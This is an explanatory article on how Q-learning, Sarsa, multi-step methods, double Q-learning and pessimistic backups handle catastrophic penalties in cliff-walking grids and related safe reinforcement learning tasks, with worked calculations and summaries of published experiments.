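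However, avoiding it can take many steps. Suppose 10% of moves slide, split equally between the two sides, as in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a similar grid with holes in the ice. From the start, moving up leads to an average of 0.056 falls before the agent gets out, and pushing left takes 20 steps on average. At C = 100, moving up is better, so the maximum selects it and the start's value includes about 5.6 points of expected penalty. Once C exceeds about 340, the maximum selects pushing left instead, and raising C further no longer lowers the start's value.

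A penalty can also change Q-learning's route without lowering the value of the start much. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, built a cliff grid where sideways moves in the edge cells slide off the cliff 20% of the time. Walking the whole edge would end in a fall in 89% of attempts. In the middle row, one above the edge, sideways moves in six of the cells slide down into an edge cell 10% of the time. Luo and Delage designed the grid so that the middle row is the best route by average return, which Q-learning maximises, while a risk-averse agent would choose the top row. An agent that has slid into an edge cell can climb straight back without danger, so the slides add only about one step on average to the middle route, compared with two for using the top row. Q-learning should leave the edge here because the chance of sliding off the cliff lowers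 the Q-value of the sideways move itself.

In other grids, no action is safe. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, gave the 4-by-12 cliff grid four kinds of weather, one clear and three with ice in different places. A move can go as intended, turn left or right, go backwards or fail, so even an agent that tries to move away from the cliff can slip backwards over it. The penalty for a fall is 50 points, and the agent returns to the start. In clear weather the short route is fairly safe, but ice raises the chance of a slip in six cells near the cliff and often makes a detour through the upper rows better. Zhao and colleagues calculate the best policy from predicted slip probabilities instead of learning it by trial and error. Given the same probabilities, discounting and rewards, Q-learning converges to the values of that policy, so its route would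 also depend on the weather.

A penalty can also get past the maximum when every route is risky. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses a 3-by-3 grid with the cliff in the centre and the start and goal in opposite corners. With probability 0.1, the environment replaces the agent's move with a random one. Every route passes through at least two cells that border the cliff, each with a 2.5% chance of slipping in, so no policy can get the risk much below 5%. These random moves have the same probabilities as ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, but a max backup includes them because they come from the environment. The neural network tested in the paper, which imitates Sarsa, took a shortest path around the cliff.

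### States without a way out

The maximum also passes the penalty back when every action in a state ends in the catastrophe. Suppose a corridor leads to a chute of two cells above a drop. Every action in the upper cell moves the agent to the lower cell, and every action in the lower cell sends it into the drop. With γ = 1, all four actions in the lower cell are worth −100, so the maximum there is −100. All four actions in the upper cell are therefore also worth −100, as is the move into the chute. In the last corridor cell, the agent can still turn back and avoid the penalty, so the maximum there is 0 and the penalty spreads no further.

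The penalty therefore exactly separates states that have a way out from states that don't. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses this property to look for conditions in which a patient will die whatever the treatment. It points out that a patient in such a dead end may live for some time while doctors keep choosing treatments in false hope. The states just before a dead end may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to act. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the delay between entering a dead end and reaching the bad ending. In its example grid, one zone pushes the agent towards a bad ending over a random number of steps, whatever the agent does.

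Discounting weakens a delayed penalty but doesn't remove it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 to failure and considers the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from a given state. This cost is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end where failure follows within H steps. For γ = 0.9 and H = 10, that minimum is 0.39, so a threshold between 0 and 0.39 separates these dead ends from safe states. Recovery RL, an earlier method, uses the expected cost under the agent's current policy instead. If that policy handles a safe state badly, the state's cost can exceed the threshold, so the method also blocks off some safe states.

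The boundary is exact only after the values have converged. In the medical paper's test grid, training stopped early, and the learned values did not identify some dead ends and incorrectly marked a corner as a dead end.

With optimistic initial values, the agent has to fall many times before the penalty reaches the move into the chute. Suppose every estimate in the chute starts at 0 and α = 1. After the first fall, three actions in the lower cell still have estimates of 0, so the maximum is still 0. The agent has to fall four times, once by each action, before the lower cell's value drops to −100. It then needs four more falls to lower the upper cell's value. The move into the chute first receives the penalty on the agent's ninth entry.

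### Returns over several steps

Q-learning's target can also use the rewards from n moves, instead of one, before it switches to the maximum:

target = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}R_{t+n} + γⁿ max_b Q(S_{t+n}, b)

Such targets speed up learning because a single backup carries a reward across several moves. But the agent was still exploring when it chose the second to nth moves. If one of them was an exploratory step off the cliff, the target for the first move includes the −100, because the maximum covers only the actions available after the nth move.

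If an agent keeps walking along the edge, each target includes the exploratory risk of n − 1 moves but leaves out the risk of the next move, where the target uses the maximum instead. That maximum is taken over values learned from the same kind of target, so the pattern repeats along the whole route. The table shows the penalty's contribution to the value of the move into the first edge cell when ε = 0.1 and a fall ends the episode.

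| n | Moves in edge cells whose risk counts | Penalty part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | −11.9 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | −18.3 |
| 11 or more | 10 of 10 | −22.4 |

With n = 2, the uncorrected target contains about half the penalty that Sarsa learns. The detour adds only two steps, so two-step Q-learning should take it on a board where one-step Q-learning stays on the edge.

### Cutting and reweighting the return

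Watkins's Q(λ) avoids this by ending the return at the first exploratory action. It keeps an eligibility trace for each state-action pair, a number that records how much credit or blame the pair gets for what happens next. Each move multiplies the existing traces by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, so more recent actions get more credit or blame. When the agent picks an action that isn't greedy, the method sets all earlier traces to zero. If that action is stepping down and the agent falls, the −100 changes only the Q-value of that step.

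The drawback is shorter returns. At ε = 0.1, 7.5% of actions aren't greedy, so the method cuts the traces about once every 13 moves. At ε = 0.3, it cuts them about once every four or five moves and loses much of the speed gained from longer returns.

Tree backup, another multi-step method, averages over all the actions at each step, using current estimates for those the agent didn't take and observed rewards for the one it did. De Asis, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* that each later reward is weighted by the product of the probabilities of the actions leading to it under the target policy, the one whose values the method learns. If the target policy is greedy, an exploratory action has probability zero, so everything after it gets zero weight. Tree backup then excludes exploratory falls, as Watkins's Q(λ) does.

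If the target policy is the agent's own ε-greedy policy, the penalty is included in the target at its proper weight of 0.025, but the later rewards count for less. De Asis (2018) points out in *A Unified View of Multi-step Temporal Difference Learning* that a four-step tree backup effectively contains fewer than four rewards. It contains about 3.6 on a run of greedy moves at ε = 0.1, but only 1.3 for an agent that picks among four actions at random. The rest of the target comes from existing estimates, which may be wrong.

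Importance sampling also corrects the target, by multiplying later rewards by the ratio of each action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the agent's behaviour. For a greedy target policy at ε = 0.1, the ratio is 0 for an exploratory action and 1.08 for a greedy one. Multiplying these ratios together can make the target very noisy. De Asis and Sutton (2018), in *Per-decision Multi-step Temporal Difference Learning with Control Variates*, tested this on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent moved at random but had to learn the values of a policy that usually went north. Four-step Expected Sarsa with importance sampling failed to learn at most settings. After they added a correction that averages zero, it learned well over a fairly wide range of settings. When the ratio is 0, the corrected target uses the estimates for the next state, which with a greedy target policy gives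 Q-learning's ordinary one-step target.

### From sampling to averaging

Q(σ) combines Sarsa and tree backup. At σ = 1 it uses only the action the agent took, at σ = 0 it averages over all actions, and in between it mixes the two. The table shows the penalty part of the target for a move into an edge cell, where the target covers that move and the next one. The estimate for stepping down is already −100 and the other estimates are zero.

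| Method | If the agent then steps down (2.5%) | If it does anything else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step Q-learning, uncorrected | −100 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree backup, greedy target policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree backup, ε-greedy target policy | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Q(σ) with σ = 0.5, ε-greedy target policy | −51.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

With accurate estimates and an ε-greedy target policy, σ changes the noise but not the average. Setting σ to 0.5 halves the standard deviation from 15.6 points to 7.8. Whether the exploratory fall counts at all depends on the target policy.

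De Asis and colleagues tested Q(σ) on a task they call mountain cliff. A car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses 1 point at each time step. If it goes past the top of the left-hand hill, it falls off a cliff, loses 100 points and returns to a random place in the valley. The agents explored with ε = 0.1, and each variant used the best step size and n found for it. One variant started at σ = 1 and multiplied σ by 0.95 after every episode, so it relied more on its estimates as they improved.

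| Average return per episode, over 500 runs | First 50 episodes | All 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa (σ = 1) | −447.3 | −173.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | −398.0 | −167.9 |
| σ shrinking from 1 | −406.3 | −163.7 |

Over all 500 episodes, tree backup did better than Sarsa but worse than σ = 0.5, though it was the best of the fixed settings late in training. De Asis later repeated the experiment with a finer representation of the car's position and speed, and the shrinking σ again did best, averaging −152.56. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2018) extended Q(σ) to eligibility traces in *A Unified Approach for Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning with Eligibility Traces* and also found that learning was faster with intermediate values of σ than with either extreme.

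The mountain-cliff results show the benefit of mixing sampling with averaging, but they don't show whether cutting the return keeps a penalty out of the learned values. Every variant learned the values of its own exploring policy, so those values were meant to include the penalties for exploratory falls. The published returns also combine falls with time steps, so a better score may reflect a faster drive rather than fewer falls.

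### Shared parameters

In a table, an update can lower one action's Q-value without changing the others. A neural network calculates all its Q-values from a shared set of adjustable numbers, called weights, so an update to one action's Q-value usually changes others too.

For example, suppose each Q-value in an edge cell is the sum of a weight shared by all four actions and a weight of its own, and all the weights start at zero. The agent steps down and loses 100 points. With a step size of 0.25, the shared weight and the weight for "down" each drop to −25. "Down" is now worth −50, and the other three actions are worth −25 each, although the agent has never tried them. The maximum is now −25, and Q-learning uses it in the next update for a move into the cell.

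When the agent moves right and nothing bad happens, the estimate for "right" rises to −12.5, then to −6.25 on the next visit, and so on towards zero. These updates also raise the shared weight, so the estimate for "down" rises from −50 towards −37.5 even though the agent hasn't tried it again. Sharing therefore makes harmless actions look worse at first and later makes the fatal one look less bad. Both errors disappear if the agent keeps trying every action, because these weights can represent the correct values exactly.

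If the representation can't tell two situations apart, the error is permanent. In the cell above the goal, "down" ends the episode successfully, but one cell to the left it leads off the cliff. A learner that treats the two cells as one has a single estimate for both moves. That estimate depends on how often the agent makes each move, so the exploration rate affects Q-learning's final values again. The values may also never settle, because combining shared parameters with off-policy learning and one-step estimates can make them diverge.

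There is little recent evidence on this. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their method that merges the 48 cells of the icy cliff grid into fewer, overlapping groups. Each group's rewards and slip probabilities are weighted averages over its cells, so a fatal move in one cell becomes a risky move for the whole group. With more groups, the resulting policies came closer to the reward of the best possible policy. This fits the idea that merging blurs the hazard, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from other errors of merging, and the method isn't Q-learning. Luo and Delage used neural networks for two other tasks, but a table for their cliff. An experiment could isolate the effect by comparing a table with a network on the same deterministic cliff and measuring the harmless actions' values after each fall.

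### Escapes that only look good

The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high because it favors estimates with upward errors. Near a hazard, this overestimate can prevent a penalty from spreading when it should.

In the icy cell from the first example, "right", "up" and "left" each lead to a fall 10% of the time and are worth −10. Suppose the agent has tried each of the three ten times and uses the average result as its estimate. The chance that a given action has produced no falls is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance that at least one of the three has produced none is 72%. In that case the maximum is 0, and the cell looks perfectly safe. On average the maximum is about −3, so the agent underestimates the unavoidable danger by about 7 points. Even after 100 tries of each action, the average maximum is only about −7.5.

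Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound on this error for rewards with normally distributed noise. With k equally good actions, N tries of each and a standard deviation of σ, where σ now stands for the noise in the rewards, the overestimate is at least

0.68 × γσ√(ln k) / √N

The results in the icy cell aren't normally distributed, but with their standard deviation of 30 points, the formula gives 6.7, close to the 7 calculated directly. Halving the error takes four times as many tries. Döring and colleagues also note that an equal overestimate everywhere does no harm, since it doesn't change which action looks best. The harm comes from overestimates that differ between places, and a hazard with rare, large penalties is much noisier than the safe ground around it.

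The lecture slides *Sequential decision making* include a standard example in which the agent can end the episode for a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning at first moves to that state far more often than exploration alone would explain, because at least one of the many actions usually has a positive estimated value by chance.

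The usual remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables and updates one of them at random after each move. It picks the action with the highest value in one table but takes that action's value from the other, so an overestimate in the first doesn't inflate the target. But this can let a penalty past the maximum even on firm ground. Suppose both tables start at zero and the agent has fallen once from an edge cell. The fall updated only the second table, where "down" is now −50. In the first table, "down" is still 0 and the other three actions are slightly below 0. On the next move into the cell, double Q-learning picks "down" from the first table and takes its value of −50 from the second, so the penalty enters the target. The error lasts until a fall also updates the first table.

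Döring and colleagues combined Q-learning and double Q-learning in an algorithm called ADDQ. It estimates how widely each action's returns vary and relies more on double Q-learning for actions whose returns vary widely compared with those of other actions in the same state. They tested it on a 4-by-4 grid with a goal, a fake goal and a region of low but very noisy rewards. Q-learning overestimated the actions leading into the noisy region and spent much of its time there, while double Q-learning greatly underestimated values. ADDQ had much smaller errors than either. On ten Atari games, the other two methods sometimes failed completely, but ADDQ never did.

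These experiments support the general claim about noisy maxima, but the grid's noisy region contains no rare catastrophe. Rare events make the problem worse than the average error suggests. If the chance of a slide in the icy cell is 1% instead of 10%, there is a 94% chance that after 50 tries of each action, at least one of the three has never caused a slide. Q-learning would therefore usually treat the cell as safe, whether the penalty for a fall is 100 points or 100,000.

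## Is the caution that Sarsa learns the right amount?

At ε = 0.1, Sarsa's fixed point on the standard cliff grid is a 15-step route, two steps longer than necessary. The extra steps protect the agent from falls that only its own exploration can cause. If the agent keeps exploring at the same rate after training, this caution is provably the right amount. If it stops exploring or meets other dangers, the caution can be too much or too little.

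### Exploration as part of the world

Suppose an agent follows its chosen policy with probability 1 − α and a fixed exploratory policy π0 with probability α. (In these formulas α is the exploration rate, not the step size. If π0 picks uniformly among all actions, α is the ε of ε-greedy exploration.) Shani and colleagues ask which policy such an agent should choose, knowing that it will not always follow it. They show that the answer is the ordinary best policy of an altered world, in which exploration is something that happens to the agent. The altered rewards and transitions are

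r_α(s, a) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r_π0(s)

P_α(s′|s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′|s, a) + α P_π0(s′|s)

where r_π0(s) and P_π0(s′|s) are averages over the actions that π0 might take in s.

In an edge cell of the standard grid, a uniformly random move earns (−1 − 1 − 1 − 100)/4 = −25.75 on average. With α = 0.1, choosing "right" in the altered grid therefore earns an average of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−25.75) = −3.475. The agent moves right 92.5% of the time, up 2.5%, left 2.5%, and over the cliff 2.5%. Choosing "up" or "left" also earns −3.475 on average. In cells that don't border the cliff, every move still earns −1. Because the altered grid sometimes replaces the chosen move with a random one, an agent that never explores there faces the same choices as an agent that explores in the standard grid.

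Every policy has the same value in the altered world as it has in the original world with exploration mixed in. A max backup in the altered world therefore finds the best policy for the exploring agent. Let T be the backup that gives each state the highest one-step target among its actions, and T^π0 the one that gives it the average target under π0. The altered world's backup is then

T_α = (1 − α)T + αT^π0

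The second term doesn't depend on the action the policy chooses, so the maximum applies only to the first. When π0 is uniform, this is the ε-greedy expectation backup written for state values.

Singh and colleagues used a similar construction in 2000 to prove their result about Sarsa with constant exploration. In their alternate problem, each action is a complete ranking of the original actions, and the agent takes the original action at each rank with a fixed probability.

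The caution can also help the agent learn. As Shani and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps falling gathers less of the experience it needs to find the best route. At ε = 0.3, more than half of attempts to walk along the edge end before the agent reaches the last few cells.

### What happens when the agent explores less

Many agents explore less after training than during it. Shani and colleagues prove that if an agent has learned the best policy for exploration rate α, keeping that policy and lowering the rate to any β below α never reduces the agent's value in any state.

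In the proof, which uses the action values from training, the greedy action in a state is worth at least as much as the average exploratory one. Lowering the exploration rate replaces some exploratory actions with greedy ones. Each replacement either increases the return or leaves it unchanged, and the total gain is the discounted sum of these amounts along the agent's path. On the cliff grid, the 15-step detour returns about −21 at ε = 0.1 and −15 without exploration.

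The result compares the agent with its own earlier performance, which can be far from the best possible. In a small example from the same paper, the agent's first move leads either to a state where every action gives a reward of 0.8, or to a state where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. The exploratory policy always moves to the second state and takes the action that gives 0. With 25% exploration, the second state is worth only 0.75, so the agent learns to choose the first state and misses the reward of 1.

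| Exploration rate after training | Value of the learned policy, before discounting |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7875 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 0% | 0.80 |

Both lower exploration rates beat 25%, as the theorem requires, but 10% beats 0%. At 10%, an exploratory first move sometimes takes the agent to the state it has learned to avoid, which is by then worth 0.9. At 0%, the agent never goes there, although it could collect 1 every time if it did.

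The guarantee also depends on the kind of exploration. Robots that choose a force or an angle usually explore by adding normally distributed noise to it, and Shani and colleagues found that reducing this noise can make an agent perform worse. In their example, the reward has one peak at −1 and another at +1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best aim is 0, which earns about 0.23 on average. If the noise stops and the agent still aims at 0, it earns about 0.21, while aiming at either peak would earn about 0.29.

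Later work studies the same step from training to use in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses the common practice of learning with noise and then switching it off. The choice of noise level involves a trade-off between the number of samples needed for learning and the performance of the noiseless policy. Too little noise can severely slow learning or leave it stuck at a poor solution. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers tasks with constraints and works out how many samples guarantee that the noiseless policy is optimal and meets them. Both papers aim to optimise the noiseless policy, whereas Sarsa with constant exploration optimises the noisy one.

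### How much can exploration cost?

Shani and colleagues also bound how far an exploring agent can fall short of the best possible value when its estimates contain errors:

largest loss ≤ αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ)

The first term is the earlier bound on how much value exploring loses when the estimates are perfect. The danger of a state, L(s), is the loss from one exploratory action there, and L is the largest value of L(s). The formula is L(s) = v*(s) − T^π0v*(s), where v* is the best possible value. On the cliff grid without discounting, L(s) is about 1 in most safe cells and between 26 and 29 in the edge cells.

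The second term is the loss from acting on wrong estimates, where δ is the largest error in the estimated state values. It shrinks as α grows, because an agent that explores more relies less on its estimates. For a fixed δ, more exploration lowers the total bound only if δ exceeds L/(2γ), which is about 14 points on the cliff grid. Errors this large can occur early in training or at large step sizes, but not in a table that has converged, so the second term gives little reason to keep exploring beside a cliff. The bound also doesn't account for how δ changes with exploration.

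### A cautious agent that never reaches the goal

On the standard grid, caution adds only two steps to the path because a safe detour exists. In 2019 Shani and colleagues tested T-Cliff-Walking, a grid without one. It also has 4 rows and 12 columns, but a barrier divides it, and the agent must go through a narrow passage to reach the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, while a fall earns −1 and ends the episode. Three cells on the starting side give a reward of 0.01 × (1 − γ) per visit, so even an agent that collected it at every step forever would gain a discounted total of only 0.01.

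The agents did badly at an exploration rate of 0.1, so the experimenters raised it to 0.3 to get them through the passage more often. But the best policy for an agent that explores this much is to stay on the starting side, because an exploratory move near the passage is too likely to be fatal. If exploration stopped, the agent would still stay there, even though it could now walk to the goal without risk. It would do no worse than in training, as the theorem guarantees, but it would miss nearly all the available reward.

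As a remedy, Shani and colleagues reduced exploration where mistakes are harmful. They set the exploration rate to 0.1 in the passage and the two cells around it and left it at 0.3 elsewhere. This improved the results of their two exploration-aware algorithms but did not help ordinary Q-learning. They ran each algorithm 2,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The remedy requires the designer to know where the danger is before training starts.

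### Five Atari games

The same paper reports tests of the idea on five Atari games in which one wrong action can suddenly end the episode. The baseline was double DQN, a neural-network version of double Q-learning. One variant averaged over exploratory actions in its target, much as Expected Sarsa does. The other kept the maximum but recorded the agent's chosen action even when exploration replaced it, so the results of exploration looked like randomness in the game. The agents explored at a rate of 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing.

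| Test score, with 90% confidence interval | Double DQN | Averaged target | Chosen action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 390 ± 5 | 392 ± 5 |
| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −19 ± 34 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 ± 191 | 1,638 ± 292 | 2,686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 15,627 ± 497 | 15,780 ± 206 | 16,082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 9,049 ± 443 | 9,491 ± 802 | 12,846 ± 241 |

Recording the chosen action clearly helped in Frostbite and Riverraid. Averaging the target made no clear difference to any test score. In Frostbite, averaging the target lowered the training score from 1,191 to 794, while recording the chosen action raised it to 1,908.

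With a table of values, both variants have the same best policy, because their Q-values rank the actions in the same order. A difference in caution therefore can't easily explain why one gained and the other lost. The more likely cause is how each update trains a neural network. Every method, including double DQN, scored higher in the test than in training, so the improvement isn't evidence for exploration-aware learning either. The Atari results show that a small change to the update can have a large effect, but they are weak evidence about the value of learned caution.

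### Caution that fades with exploration

Sarsa's caution comes from exploration and fades as the agent explores less. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning if the agent never stops trying every action but its choices become greedy in the limit, a condition they call GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration").

In the proof, Sarsa's target is Q-learning's target minus the amount by which the agent's next action falls short of the best one. This shortfall averages closer to zero as exploratory actions become rarer. With the values from the first worked example, the average shortfall in the edge cell five steps from the goal is 2.8 points at ε = 0.1, 0.28 at ε = 0.01 and 0.028 at ε = 0.001. With a penalty of 100, the edge route becomes better again once ε drops below about 0.008.

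One schedule that meets the condition sets ε to c/n on the agent's nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. The sum of c/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent never stops trying any action, but the sum grows extremely slowly. With c = 0.9 and four actions, an agent that visits a cell a million times makes a given exploratory move there only about three times. An agent on the detour would therefore seldom enter the edge cells, and ε would stay high in them. The caution could then outlast any practical training run, even though, by the theorem, it eventually disappears. If ε instead falls in every cell after each episode, the caution can disappear much sooner.

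An agent that makes no other mistakes is better off without the caution. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the policy that Sarsa learns as exploratory "and, therefore, suboptimal", and suggests that this may be why researchers in that field have not used the method. But a designer who picked Sarsa because it keeps its distance from hazards can lose that distance by changing the exploration schedule, even if the penalty and the cliff stay the same. Building pessimism into the backup avoids this dependence on exploration but risks other errors.

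Keeping ε constant preserves Sarsa's caution, but the convergence proof for constant exploration still needs step sizes that shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent therefore keeps exploring but no longer learns from it. Singh and colleagues call this "somewhat self-contradictory". On the cliff grid, an agent on the 15-step detour would keep losing about 6 points per episode to this exploration. A constant step size lets the agent keep learning, which is useful if the environment may change, but Sarsa's estimates then stay noisy.

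### Errors that outlast training

Caution remains useful if something else makes the agent stray after exploration stops. For example, a robot trained in a simulator with perfect motors may have real motors that sometimes send it the wrong way. If those errors resemble exploratory moves, the earlier hand calculation approximates the returns of the edge route and the detour one row above it.

| Share of moves replaced by a random one after training | Edge route | Detour |
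|---|---|---|
| 0% | −13 | −15 |
| 1% | −16 | −15.4 |
| 5% | −29 | −17 |
| 10% | −48 | −21 |

The detour loses 2 points if the motors turn out to be perfect and saves 12 if they go wrong 5% of the time. On this grid, then, Sarsa's caution gives up a little reward to protect against a larger loss. In T-Cliff-Walking, being cautious meant giving up nearly the whole value of the goal.

If the designer knows the rate of motor errors, they can match it by setting ε to the same rate in training. Suppose the motors will replace 2% of moves with random ones. Training Sarsa in an error-free simulator with ε fixed at 0.02 makes the altered world identical to the real one, so the best policy in training is also the best in use. Starting with a higher ε would speed up the search, as long as ε then came down to 0.02 and not to zero.

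Real errors may be unlike exploration, though. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the deployed agent down one cell on 10% of its moves. In the row above the edge cells, two gusts in succession will make the agent fall if it tries to climb back after the first. The chance of this is about 1 in 100 per column, compared with 1 in 1,600 for a fall caused by two exploratory moves at ε = 0.1. Over ten columns, the agent would lose roughly 10 points to falls. On the top row it would lose about 1 point to falls but take two more steps. Sarsa trained at ε = 0.1 without wind has its fixed point on the lower detour, which would be too close to the cliff and score about 7 points less than the top row. A robot that only sometimes failed to move, with no other fault, would need no detour. Sarsa learns the same route in all these cases because the exploration rate is always 10%.

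If the wind blows during training too, Q-learning also learns to keep away, since it averages over the environment's randomness. Sarsa adds caution about exploration, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be once exploration ends. The strongest case for relying on Sarsa's caution after training is therefore narrow, because it requires errors that are absent from training, resemble exploratory moves, and occur about as often.

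### When the hazards move

Learned caution also depends on the agent having met the hazard. Wu and Sims tested how well a form of Sarsa copes when hazards change. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, is the softmax Sarsa with a charge for departing from the agent's usual mix of actions. It subtracts the charge from each reward:

charge = β [log π(a|s) − log p(a)]

Here p(a) is the overall frequency of action a, and β sets the size of the charge. An agent that moves right nearly everywhere incurs a small charge for moving right and a larger one for an action it uses in only a few cells. "MI" stands for mutual information, which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the state. The charge keeps this dependence low.

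They trained the agent on a sequence of 20 cliff grids, with 100 episodes on each. One was the standard grid, and the other 19 also had three monsters that ended the episode, placed in random cells. To measure the damage from a change of grid, they subtracted the average return in the last 20 episodes on the old grid from the average in the first 20 on the new one. They did this for 51 values of β between 0 and 5, with 50 runs for each.

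Returns dropped sharply after each change when β was small. A larger β made the drops smaller but also lowered the returns at the end of each block. When β was large enough, returns rose after a change. Wu and Sims caution that this rise doesn't necessarily mean the agent transferred anything useful, because an agent with a large β learns slowly and may still have been improving when the grid changed.

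The results fit a limit that also applies to ordinary Sarsa. Its values reflect only the hazards met in training, weighted by the chance of exploring into them. If a monster is later placed on the agent's detour around the cliff, the agent has to run into it before the values change. A less specialised policy loses less reward from such a change partly because it was getting less before. MI-SARSA is a model of how limited attention and memory might shape learning, and the experiment doesn't separate how its information penalty affects caution from how it affects learning speed.

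### Learning without falling

Sarsa learns caution from falls, and even when its agent takes the route along the top row, it still occasionally falls from the start cell. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not where each fall destroys a robot.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a stricter requirement, that the agent should not visit unsafe states even during training. All its experience comes from a behaviour policy that stays within a known safe set. This policy needn't be good at the task, but it must be random enough to explore the safe region. The method then learns Q-values with the target

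r + γλ ln Σ_b π̃(b|s′) e^(Q(s′, b)/λ)

where π̃ is the safe policy mixed with a small share of uniformly random choice. This is the same kind of logarithmic average as mellowmax, but it weights actions by π̃ instead of equally. An action that the safe policy hardly ever takes counts for little, and λ sets how strongly the method holds to the safe policy. The final policy picks each action with a probability proportional to π̃(a|s) e^(Q(s, a)/λ).

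On a 4-by-4 Frozen Lake grid, the goal gave a reward of 1 and the holes carried no penalty. The safe policy never chose an action that led into a hole. The new method and ordinary Q-learning, trained on the same safe behaviour, both learned policies that outperformed the safe policy. The new method converged faster and varied less over five runs, while ordinary Q-learning overestimated values near the holes. Ordinary Q-learning's success suggests that much of the safety came from the data.

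On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9° as unsafe. A conventional controller supplied the safe behaviour. With only two actions, left and right, their method reached the best possible performance. Across most settings and levels of return, it also tilted the pole less than other methods with similar returns. When the force could vary continuously and the method had to estimate the safe policy from recorded data, it became overly conservative and scored poorly. They attribute this to errors in the estimated policy. They also assume that the behaviour policy is safe, but acknowledge that in practice it may occasionally reach unsafe states.

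Actions that the agent never tries keep their initial values. On Frozen Lake, the Q-values of moves into holes stayed at zero, which is harmless there because no true value is lower. On the cliff grid every true value is negative, so an untried "down" with a value of 0 would look like the best action. The weighting by π̃ only partly corrects this. For example, "right" might be worth −5 in an edge cell and "up" and "left" −7, with a safe policy that picks these three equally often and has 1% uniform choice mixed in. The formula for the final policy then gives "down" a probability of 47% at λ = 1. At λ = 10 this drops to 0.5%, but the agent picks "right" only 38% of the time and wanders. Starting "down" below −113, or removing it from the choices, would solve the problem, but both require the designer to supply the knowledge that stepping down is bad.

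Safe exploration also removes the source of Sarsa's caution. If the agent's policy on the cliff grid never picks a fatal action, the falling probability F(s) is zero everywhere, and an expectation backup passes no penalty back. Sarsa and Expected Sarsa then learn no penalty for walking along the edge, and neither does Q-learning. The edge is the right route for an agent that always moves exactly as intended, and the agent reaches the goal without falling. But if its motors fail after training, one wrong step can send it over the cliff.

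## What if the backup expects worse choices than the agent makes?

A designer can build caution into the backup by assuming that the agent will sometimes choose badly, even if it never does. Unlike Sarsa's caution, this kind doesn't fade when the agent stops exploring.

### The β-pessimistic backup

Gaskett proposed a rule of this kind in 2003 and named it β-pessimistic Q-learning. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give its target as

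r + γ[(1 − β) max_b Q(s′, b) + β min_b Q(s′, b)]

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst next action. The rule is Q-learning when β = 0, and when β = 1 it learns the values for an agent that makes the most damaging choice at every later step.

In the first worked example, the edge cell had Q-values of −5, −7, −7 and −113. With β = 0.1 the cell is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−113) = −15.8, about twice as bad as the −7.8 that Expected Sarsa gives it at ε = 0.1. With β = 0.5 it is worth −59.

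The agent still has to learn that stepping down is bad. If every estimate starts at zero and the agent has never stepped down from a cell, "down" doesn't have the lowest estimate there, so the cell looks safe. After one fall from the cell, the backup includes the danger even if the agent never explores again.

In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) use the same backup but interpret β as the probability that an adversary takes control of the next action. Their method is intended for power grids and other critical systems, where attacks are rare and nobody wants to wait for one in order to learn from it. They prove that the values converge for a fixed β and approach Q-learning's values as β shrinks to zero. They also describe a version that replaces the maximum with Expected Sarsa's average, so the values account for both exploration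 and attacks.

### A worst action or a worst outcome?

Pessimism can also concern chance. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the average return can be a treacherous guide and proposed judging a policy by its worst possible return. In an example of Heger's that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy earns 1 point more than another on average, but its worst return is 266 points lower. Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning, is

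Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max_b Q̂(s′, b)]

The estimate never rises because it is the lowest target the agent has seen for that action, however rarely that target occurs. But the target still contains a maximum, so the estimate reflects bad luck followed by good choices.

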